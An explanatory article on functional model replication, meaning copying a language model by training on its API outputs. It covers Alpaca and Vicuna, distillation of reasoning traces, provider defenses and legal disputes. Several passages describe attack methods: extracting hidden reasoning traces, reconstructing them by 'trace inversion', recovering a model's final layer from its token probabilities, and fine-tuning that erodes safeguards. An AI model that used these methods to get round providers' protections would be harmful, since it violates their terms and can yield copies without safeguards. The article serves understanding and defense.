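# Functional Model Replication: Copying a Language Model's Capabilities Through Its API

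## What functional model replication is and how it works

Functional model replication means training one language model on the outputs of another so that it performs like the original. The people doing it never obtain the original model. They send it prompts and train their own model on the prompts and replies. The copy behaves like the original, at least on the kinds of task the prompts covered, but its internals may be quite different.

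A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's *weights*, which the developer sets during training. Large models have billions of them. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights on their own servers and offer an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and get a reply. *Fine-tuning* is training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is called *distillation* when another model generated the examples. The model that generated them is the *teacher*, and the model trained on them is the *student*.

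Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and notes that the leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The same post accuses three other labs of distilling Anthropic's Claude models without permission. Unauthorized distillation has no settled name. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls it "adversarial distillation". The term is "model extraction attacks" in a bill in Congress that CNAS discusses, and "functional model replication" in a widely used list of security risks.

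### The OWASP entry

That list comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that ranks common software risks for developers and security teams. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is the tenth entry in OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). It includes functional model replication as one of seven examples of the vulnerability and as Scenario #5 in its sample attacks. In that scenario, an attacker uses a model's API to generate synthetic training data and fine-tunes another model on it, which yields "a functional equivalent".

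Most of the entry's other examples don't involve copying. They include floods of oversized inputs, queries built to use up computing time, and "denial of wallet", where an attacker runs up the victim's cloud bill. According to OWASP, all of the attacks exploit the same weakness, which is that the application lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model to produce an output). Someone who can query without limit can crash the service, bankrupt its owner, or collect enough answers to train a rival model. RAND's *Model Extraction* also links copying to unlimited queries, explaining that without rate limits, an attacker can collect thousands of input-output pairs and train a copycat for a fraction of the original's cost.

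Classifying replication as excessive resource use makes sense when an operator has set no quotas. It makes less sense when the copier pays for every query and stays within the limits, because this doesn't degrade anyone's service or cost the provider anything. Any harm comes later, from what the copier does with the text. The volumes can also be small: the best-known early replication needed 52,000 examples and an API bill under $500, which would hardly stand out among business accounts.

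OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on August 3, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* confirms this. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the revised category still includes the theft of intellectual property through model cloning. The summary does not cover individual attack scenarios, so "Scenario #5" is best cited as 2025 wording.

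Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the new edition, attributes the climb to a new emphasis on "cost asymmetry", meaning that an attacker can now trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing, particularly in models that reason at length before answering. The climb therefore isn't a sign that copying has become more common. The ranking is also based mostly on opinion, since according to Invicti a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of it and a collection of recorded incidents for one quarter.

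### From prompts to a trained student

In a replication project, the developer first chooses which tasks to cover. The student will resemble the teacher mainly on tasks it has examples of, so the prompts determine which abilities it can learn. For a coding assistant, the developer collects coding problems. A general chatbot needs many kinds of requests, which developers often have a model write because having people write them is slow and expensive.

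Next, the developer sends each prompt to the teacher and stores it with the teacher's answer. Some teachers also return a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer, which gives the student far more to imitate than the answer alone.

The developer then filters the pairs, because a student will imitate mistakes and refusals as readily as good answers. They remove near-duplicates and incomplete replies. When answers can be checked, for example by running a program's tests, the developer can also remove wrong ones, which makes the remaining examples better on average than the teacher's unfiltered output.

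The developer then fine-tunes the student on the examples, almost always starting from a *base model* that already handles language well. The examples therefore only have to redirect abilities that someone else has paid to build. Finally, the developer compares the student with the teacher on prompts held back from training. It is much disputed whether a good result means that the student has acquired the teacher's abilities or mostly its style.

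The fine-tuning step explains why text alone is enough. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*. For one prompt and one reply from the teacher, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's reply and p is the probability that the *student* gives to each of them. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher's reply consists of two tokens, "Canberra" and a full stop. If the student gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.9, the loss (in natural logarithms) is 1.61 + 0.11, or about 1.72. Training nudges the weights so that both tokens become more likely. At 0.6 and 0.95 the loss is down to about 0.56.

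Every quantity in that calculation comes from the student. The teacher supplies only text, so the developer doesn't need access to its weights or token probabilities. The two models can also use different tokenizers, because the developer can convert the teacher's reply into the student's tokens before training begins.

Distillation in its classic form asks for more. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained the student to match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities over the possible answers. That is richer information: it shows that "Canberra" was nearly certain and "Sydney" a distant second, where plain text shows only the winner. But text carries the same information in diluted form. If q is the teacher's distribution over the next token and the reply is a random draw from q, then the average loss on that token equals

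H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two are identical. So a student that minimizes its loss over enough sampled text moves toward the teacher's probabilities, even though the student's developer never sees them. It takes many samples to convey what one list of probabilities would. This result holds only for the kinds of prompt in the training set, and only if the replies are faithful samples. If the provider makes its model favor the most likely tokens, or the developer filters the replies, the student moves toward a different distribution.

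### Alpaca and Vicuna

Two academic projects from March 2023 made the method famous. OpenAI withdrew Alpaca's teacher model in January 2024, and later models have long since surpassed both student models. The projects remain useful because their methods and costs are public.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford described the first in *Alpaca: A Strong, Replicable Instruction-Following Model* (2023). They started with 175 human-written instructions with sample answers, taken from an earlier project called Self-Instruct. They showed a few at a time to text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's best models, and had it write similar instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. The student was the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the smallest in a family of models that Meta had released to researchers the month before. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight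 A100 chips, which the team estimated would cost less than $100. They released the result for non-commercial research only.

Five of the student authors then compared pairs of answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

That near-tie is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 179 judgments, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with judges preferring Alpaca anywhere from 43% to 58% of the time. The judges had also built the model, and the test prompts came from the same Self-Instruct project as the seed tasks. The $600 total leaves out the cost of building the base model. Alpaca's training took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours, whereas Meta reported about 82,000 for training the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on the same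 type of chip. Alpaca showed that turning a capable base model into a passable imitation of a commercial assistant had become very cheap, although building the base model was still expensive.

Vicuna appeared about two weeks later, from a team drawn mainly from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego. Chiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Vicuna: An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90% ChatGPT Quality*, used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing them, rather than generating training data themselves. The conversations were often many turns long, and the team computed the loss only on the chatbot's side, so the student learned to answer like ChatGPT without learning to write like its users. Training the 13-billion-weight version cost around $300.

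To evaluate the models, the team asked each one 80 questions and had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, score the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. The team called the evaluation non-scientific, and the scale is generous. In a separate pairing, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694 without any fine-tuning. A model can evidently get about three-quarters of a good chatbot's score without being trained to chat, so the 92% figure is a poor guide to how much of ChatGPT's ability carried over to Vicuna.

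### Other ways of taking a model

Stealing a model's weights usually requires a break-in or an insider, and it gives the thief the original model with all its abilities and flaws, including those nobody has thought to test. Replication requires only the access that any customer has, but it produces an approximation that becomes less reliable as tasks differ more from the training prompts.

A third method is to calculate some of the model's weights from the API's replies. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which OWASP cites in its entry. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of numbers, the hidden state, by a large matrix to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have tens of thousands of tokens, but the hidden state has only a thousand or two entries, so the lists of scores can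 vary in only as many independent directions as the hidden state has entries. The team found the hidden state's exact size by collecting enough lists to count these directions. The same calculation recovered the matrix, up to a mathematical transformation that does not change the model's behavior. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models. The attack depended on API features that revealed token probabilities and let users shift them. It recovered only the final layer, which is not enough to run a chatbot.

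OWASP lists functional replication separately from "model extraction via API", which it describes as using crafted queries to rebuild part of a model or a "shadow model". It says functional replication gets around traditional query-based methods but doesn't explain what this means. Most likely, it means that hiding probabilities blocks an attack like Carlini's but doesn't prevent a student model from training on plain text. RAND defines model extraction as replicating a model's function by systematically querying it, which includes functional replication. This broader usage, which treats functional replication as one of several forms of extraction, is more practical.

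The difference between replication and a company distilling its own model is who owns the original model. Both can use the same loss function. The owner has technical advantages, since it can read the model's full probabilities and collect as many samples as it can afford. But an owner who trained only on the model's text would be following the same procedure that produced Alpaca.

### Hard cases

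Vicuna is a case of functional replication that falls outside OWASP's category. Its developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs so that it would perform like ChatGPT. In Scenario #5, the attacker generates the training data through the API, but Vicuna's developers did not have to send ChatGPT any training prompts, because thousands of unconnected people had already prompted it for their own reasons. A usage quota would not have caught this, since there was no excessive use. OWASP's category therefore seems to describe one way of copying a model rather than copying in general.

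Training on model-written text that happens to be in a web crawl is not functional model replication, because the developer isn't trying to match a particular model's performance. The public web now contains a great deal of model-written prose, so any large crawl will include some. The loss is computed on this text exactly as it was on Alpaca's examples, and the trained model may pick up some of the teacher's habits. The distinction is less clear if the developer deliberately selects chatbot transcripts from the crawl, which is close to what Vicuna's team did with ShareGPT.

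The hardest case to classify is a teacher that only grades. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are outputs, so this counts as distillation in the broad sense, but the loss above does not apply because the teacher supplies no text to imitate. The student gets a single number for each answer instead of the hundreds of tokens it would get from imitation. It ends up closer to what the teacher approves of than to what the teacher would have written, so it could in principle become better than the teacher. Under OWASP's wording, this is not functional replication, since the teacher's answers never become training data. The teacher's provider may still object, because it also paid to develop its model's judgment.

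## How much capability the copy acquires

A student model can pick up its teacher's style (tone, length and layout), get better at the kinds of task the developer sampled, or become more capable in general, including at tasks that nobody sent to the teacher. The evaluations of Alpaca and Vicuna couldn't distinguish these gains, because a judge who compares two chat answers reacts to style and substance together.

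### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, set out to measure them separately. The Berkeley team trained three base models to imitate ChatGPT: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They also varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

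About 70 paid raters then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than their base models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions). Training on more ChatGPT conversations left these scores flat or lowered them.

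The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA before imitation training also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt match in this way 83% of the time, so the student had almost no room left to improve on this measure. Asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, one student produced an overview, a bulleted list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong, which raters without expertise could easily miss.

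Skill on a specific task did transfer, even though general ability did not. In a narrower experiment, the team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, and trained on those alone. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA's score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad mix of conversations had lowered the score to 15.

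Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the base model matters more than imitation. Larger base models scored steadily higher, while larger imitation datasets didn't help. The team argued that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2023, but that evidence came from weak base models trained on ordinary chat answers, and the team noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and only direct imitation.

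### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could read its reasoning traces, and its license allowed distillation. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes distilling it into six smaller Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned these models on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning, and gave them no further training.

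DeepSeek also took the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. This method rewards the model's own correct attempts at problems and needs no teacher. The two versions scored as follows, in percent:

| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 (500 math problems) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
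| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

AIME has only 30 problems, but a gap of 25.6 points is still almost eight of them. Reinforcement learning can do better than the results in the right-hand column. In March 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that relied heavily on reinforcement learning and came close to R1 on AIME. DeepSeek's comparison shows that distillation was the easier way to get a good small model once R1 existed.

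These are gains in skill on sampled tasks, since the tests and most of the samples covered math, science and programming. They are much broader than the gain on factual questions in 2023, because the students had to solve problems they hadn't seen. But they can't be attributed to the traces alone, because Qwen was a far stronger base model than the original LLaMA and the amount of data had also grown. R1's traces average about 6,100 tokens on one public problem set. At that length, 600,000 of them would total about 3.7 billion tokens, roughly 25 times the largest dataset in the Berkeley study.

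Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) ran a cleaner test in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, fine-tuning small students on R1's replies to 10,000 questions, with and without the reasoning traces. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and math questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 28.3% before training, 21.6% after training on answers alone, and 43.7% after training with traces. On MATH500, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 42.1% before training, 44.0% after training on answers alone, and 59.6% after training with traces.

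The loss function helps explain the difference. For a question x, a trace t and an answer y, the student's loss splits into two parts:

−log p(t, y | x) = −log p(t | x) − log p(y | x, t)

The loss on the working is a sum over many small steps. The loss on the answer is easy to reduce, because the answer nearly follows from the working. Training on the answer alone minimizes −log p(y | x), which requires the student to get from question to answer without intermediate steps.

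A student trained only on the answer "408" for 17 × 24 can memorize the product, but that helps little with 17 × 26. A trace that reads 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 contains a method that works for other numbers, and each step is simple enough to learn. The student can then write out its own steps on new problems. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation. This is probably also why bare answers made Qwen worse, because they trained it to skip working that it would otherwise have written down.

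### Hiding the traces

Providers have a reason to hide reasoning traces if they are good training material. OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and published evidence for this policy in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20, 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes the experiment in some detail.

The teacher, a model of the same class as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces. It then trained both lightly with reinforcement learning and evaluated them on two security tests.

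With the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on exact traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The student trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%. But with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Exact traces seem to have taught the student to use long reasoning well, which doesn't help when its reasoning has to be short.

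This result extends a little beyond skill on the sampled tasks, since the training work was defensive and ExploitBench measures attack. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of exact traces can transfer skills beyond the original work, even when that work was permitted. The experiment covers one starting model, and OpenAI says it is continuing with other students and training methods. The scores compare the two students with each other, not with their starting model, so they don't measure how much either one gained.

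Hiding reasoning traces only helps if attackers can't get the model to repeat them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that tried to extract them. To test its defenses, OpenAI had six attacker models try to obtain hidden traces. The attackers could adjust their approach as they went, but saw only what an outside user would see. Their average success rate at extracting the reasoning behind earlier prompts was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its launch defenses and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current prompt, the rates were 22.9% and 0.9%.

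Both the model and the defenses changed between the two tests, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop. Still, the drop is large enough to matter in practice. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September made 16,000 attempts over two days. If 0.2% of them had succeeded, the operators would have had about 32 traces, far too few to train a useful student. But a copier can still collect the answers and summaries that every customer receives. The extraction test measures how often hidden text leaks and doesn't measure how much a student can learn from those ordinary outputs.

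### Training on reconstructed reasoning

Zhang and colleagues studied this case using a method they call trace inversion. They trained a separate model on an open model's traces to write a plausible reasoning trace for a given question, answer and summary. They then applied it to 10,000 replies, bought for $173, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning, and fine-tuned students on the result. The generated traces have to be good training text, but they don't have to match the teacher's actual reasoning.

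The team tried this with R1 as the open model and again with a much weaker one, a 1.5-billion-weight student of R1. These are the students' scores in percent:

| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student as released) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
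| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Reconstructed traces, using R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Reconstructed traces, using the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |

Reconstructed traces beat GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries by a wide margin in every column, but this is a weak comparison because the answers and summaries left both students worse than they were before training. R1's own traces did as well as the reconstructed ones or better in three of the four columns, so somebody who can download R1 for free would have gained little by querying GPT-5.4 mini.

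Zhang and colleagues note that R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good, and expect the method to be most useful when the teacher is far ahead of any open model. The last two rows of the table come closer to this. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with reconstructed traces, compared with 19.7% with the weak model's own traces. But the original Qwen already scored 28.3%, and on a test of about 500 questions a gain of three points could be chance. GPT-5.4 mini itself scored 85.1%. The experiment shows that hiding a teacher's reasoning doesn't make its replies useless, but it transferred only a modest amount of capability. More data might transfer more. With R1 as the open model, Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

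Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger case against relying on hidden traces as a defense. They argue that researchers usually test defenses right after distillation, whereas a real copier would then train the student by reinforcement learning. When they added that step, data easily obtained from current APIs improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did.

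Exact traces kept their advantage in OpenAI's experiment, which also included reinforcement learning. At the largest budget, the advantage shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro and grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. The tasks, the amount of reinforcement learning, or OpenAI's choice of comparison may account for the disagreement. The weaker student learned from summaries as users see them, which the table above suggests are poor training material, while a determined copier would try to improve them first. OpenAI has good evidence that exact traces are worth protecting, but much weaker evidence that protecting them stops a capable copier, particularly in subjects like math and programming, where reinforcement learning can check the student's answers automatically.

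### What hidden reasoning costs users

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning traces because users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous agent is doing. Traces don't always reliably show how a model reached its answer, as O'Shei concedes, but they often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A user who can't see them may notice only after the agent has done damage.

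A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. In one example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.4 mini had to find the number k that makes one combination of vectors parallel to another. The summary of its reasoning begins, "first, I'll compute k as a + b", which makes no sense, yet the final answer is correct. Someone checking the work from the summary would have found an error that probably wasn't in the reasoning, and could just as easily miss a real one.

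The new protections also make some software more expensive to run. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's API now discards a model's stored reasoning if a developer changes an earlier part of the conversation, for instance by shortening an old tool result to save space. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which adds cost and delay and can make the answer worse. Developers can avoid this by only adding to the conversation, or by using OpenAI's tool for condensing it.

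### What doesn't carry over

Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion about base models has held up well. A strong teacher can't make up for a weak base model. DeepSeek trained all six of its students on the same 800,000 samples, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen to 72.6% for the 32-billion-weight one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on R1's traces, while Llama scored only 23.8%.

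Some of what looks like copied capability may already have been in the student. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on financial reasoning by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then trained a second copy on its own answers, after giving it hints about its mistakes. The two did equally well on a test of financial reasoning. The work comes from CTGT, which markets AI to the finance industry, but the second copy is a good control that the other experiments lack. Without it, a higher score after distillation doesn't prove that the improvement came from the teacher.

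There is little evidence that the copy acquires general ability. The 2023 benchmarks showed no general improvement, and later experiments tested students on the subjects they had trained on or closely related ones, such as attack and defense in cybersecurity. A student that matches its teacher in math could still be far behind it in law or medicine.

A copy may lack the original model's safeguards, because the copier may not want them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicit distillation copies a model's capabilities without "proportionally robust safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives a similar warning. Both warnings are predictions about what copiers will do, not measurements of student models.

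The available measurements suggest that the student learns safeguards, like skills, if they are in the training data. ChatGPT often declined questionable requests, and the conversations that Gudibande and colleagues collected included some of those refusals. Their students produced less toxic text when trained on more imitation data, because they had learned to decline such requests too.

Yu and colleagues found the reverse when the data left out the relevant topics. They wrote pairs of matching questions, one on a subject politically sensitive in China and one on a similar event elsewhere, and had four AI judges score the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. In the 76 most political pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher on the Chinese subjects. The student that had learned finance from it showed no meaningful gap, and neither did the same model before training. Political censorship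 is a trained habit of refusing or evading, though not a safety measure, and the student didn't learn it from finance examples. A refusal to help with weapons might well be lost in the same way.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes the one known exception, in which a student can acquire a teacher's traits from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The effect appeared when the teacher and student shared a base model and generally disappeared when they didn't. Someone copying a closed model through its API would rarely have its base model, so the effect is unlikely to preserve the teacher's safeguards.

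The student may also lose some of its own safeguards, even if the copier doesn't intend it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that training two chat models on harmless examples, including the 52,000 in the Alpaca dataset, made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

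## When copying is unauthorized, and what the allegations show

Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's owner has forbidden it, and the owners of the leading closed models forbid it mainly to competitors. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", Anthropic barred them from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", and Google barred them from using the Gemini API "to develop models that compete with the Services". A company that fine-tunes a small model on GPT's answers to sort its own support tickets probably isn't competing with OpenAI. OpenAI even offers business customers tools for distilling its models, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out.

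Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab that uses Claude breaks Anthropic's rules whatever its purpose.

These terms can affect a project even when nobody enforces them. The Stanford team released Alpaca under a non-commercial license, citing OpenAI's ban on competing models and LLaMA's own non-commercial license.

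### What the law adds

Contractual restrictions on copying depend on a direct contractual relationship between the parties, as Guan notes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*. Someone who opens an account and collects the outputs has that relationship with the provider, but a company that later buys the transcripts may not. Even against the account holder, the provider has to prove who acted, what they intended and what measurable harm they caused. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* describes this as hard when the queries come through many accounts and intermediaries.

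A provider could in principle enforce copyright in its model's output against later recipients, but it may not hold any. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't supply enough human authorship to protect an AI's output, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights the company has in the output to the user.

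Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Ordinary answers fit this definition poorly because anyone with an account can get them. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they were doing so. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that operators had obtained it. A trade secret claim over hidden reasoning therefore looks more plausible than it did in July, though it is still untested.

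The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, may also apply. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a service's terms generally isn't enough to violate the law. But Sokhansanj argues that using false accounts to return after a provider has cut off access could violate it, and cites a case in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get records from a public website.

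No court appears to have ruled on whether distilling a language model through its API is unlawful. The New York Times reported that courts had not explicitly decided the trade secret question, according to an excerpt on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's website (*The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) treats liability for copyright infringement, trade secret misappropriation and breach of contract as open questions. It is therefore fair to call the practice "unauthorized", but calling it "theft" makes an accusation that no court appears to have endorsed.

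### The case against DeepSeek

Accusations of distillation usually treat four claims as one: that a company obtained a model's outputs, that it broke the owner's terms to get them, that it trained on them, and that the training materially improved its model. A provider's logs are good evidence of access and often of a breach, but they can't show what the company did with the outputs, let alone how much training on them improved its model.

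Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but nobody published the evidence.

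DeepSeek's fullest reply came with the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3, the base model for R1, had trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them intentionally. This denial of deliberate training on OpenAI's outputs doesn't settle whether employees collected outputs for other purposes, and it doesn't cover Claude. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but thought other labs' replications showed that its method probably worked without them.

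In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, which quotes the memo, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways" and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI's allegations a year earlier were much less specific about access and breach.

Anthropic published its own findings the same month. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude and used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. Users of these accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a rubric, and produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. It's hard to see why a rival lab would want these in bulk except for training, so Anthropic's findings make it likely that DeepSeek both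 accessed Claude and trained on its outputs.

The broadest accusation came in September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies list twelve US models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 on December 26, 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, and most of the listed models didn't yet exist publicly:

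| Model on the agencies' list | First public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names of OpenAI products. They may be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

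The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. That would explain some of the list. But Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after R1's May update, and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give. The list may be a careless summary of sound intelligence, but it is weak evidence about the original R1, released in January 2025. The only listed models that could have contributed to that release belong to the GPT-4 family, and none of those was a reasoning model. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for R1.

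DeepSeek's later conduct is better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude, showing them Claude's replies as its own, and saving exchanges for training. Anthropic has not published its logs either, and it is a competitor that has long supported export controls on China. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and the government all describe similar behavior. There is now strong evidence that DeepSeek obtained outputs against the owners' terms, and it probably trained on them. There is much less evidence that the original R1 depended on them.

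### The other campaigns

Anthropic has accused a growing number of Chinese companies. These are its counts of their exchanges with Claude:

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May–July) |
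| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic had first accused Alibaba in June, in a letter to US senators and White House officials. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the letter, Anthropic alleged nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

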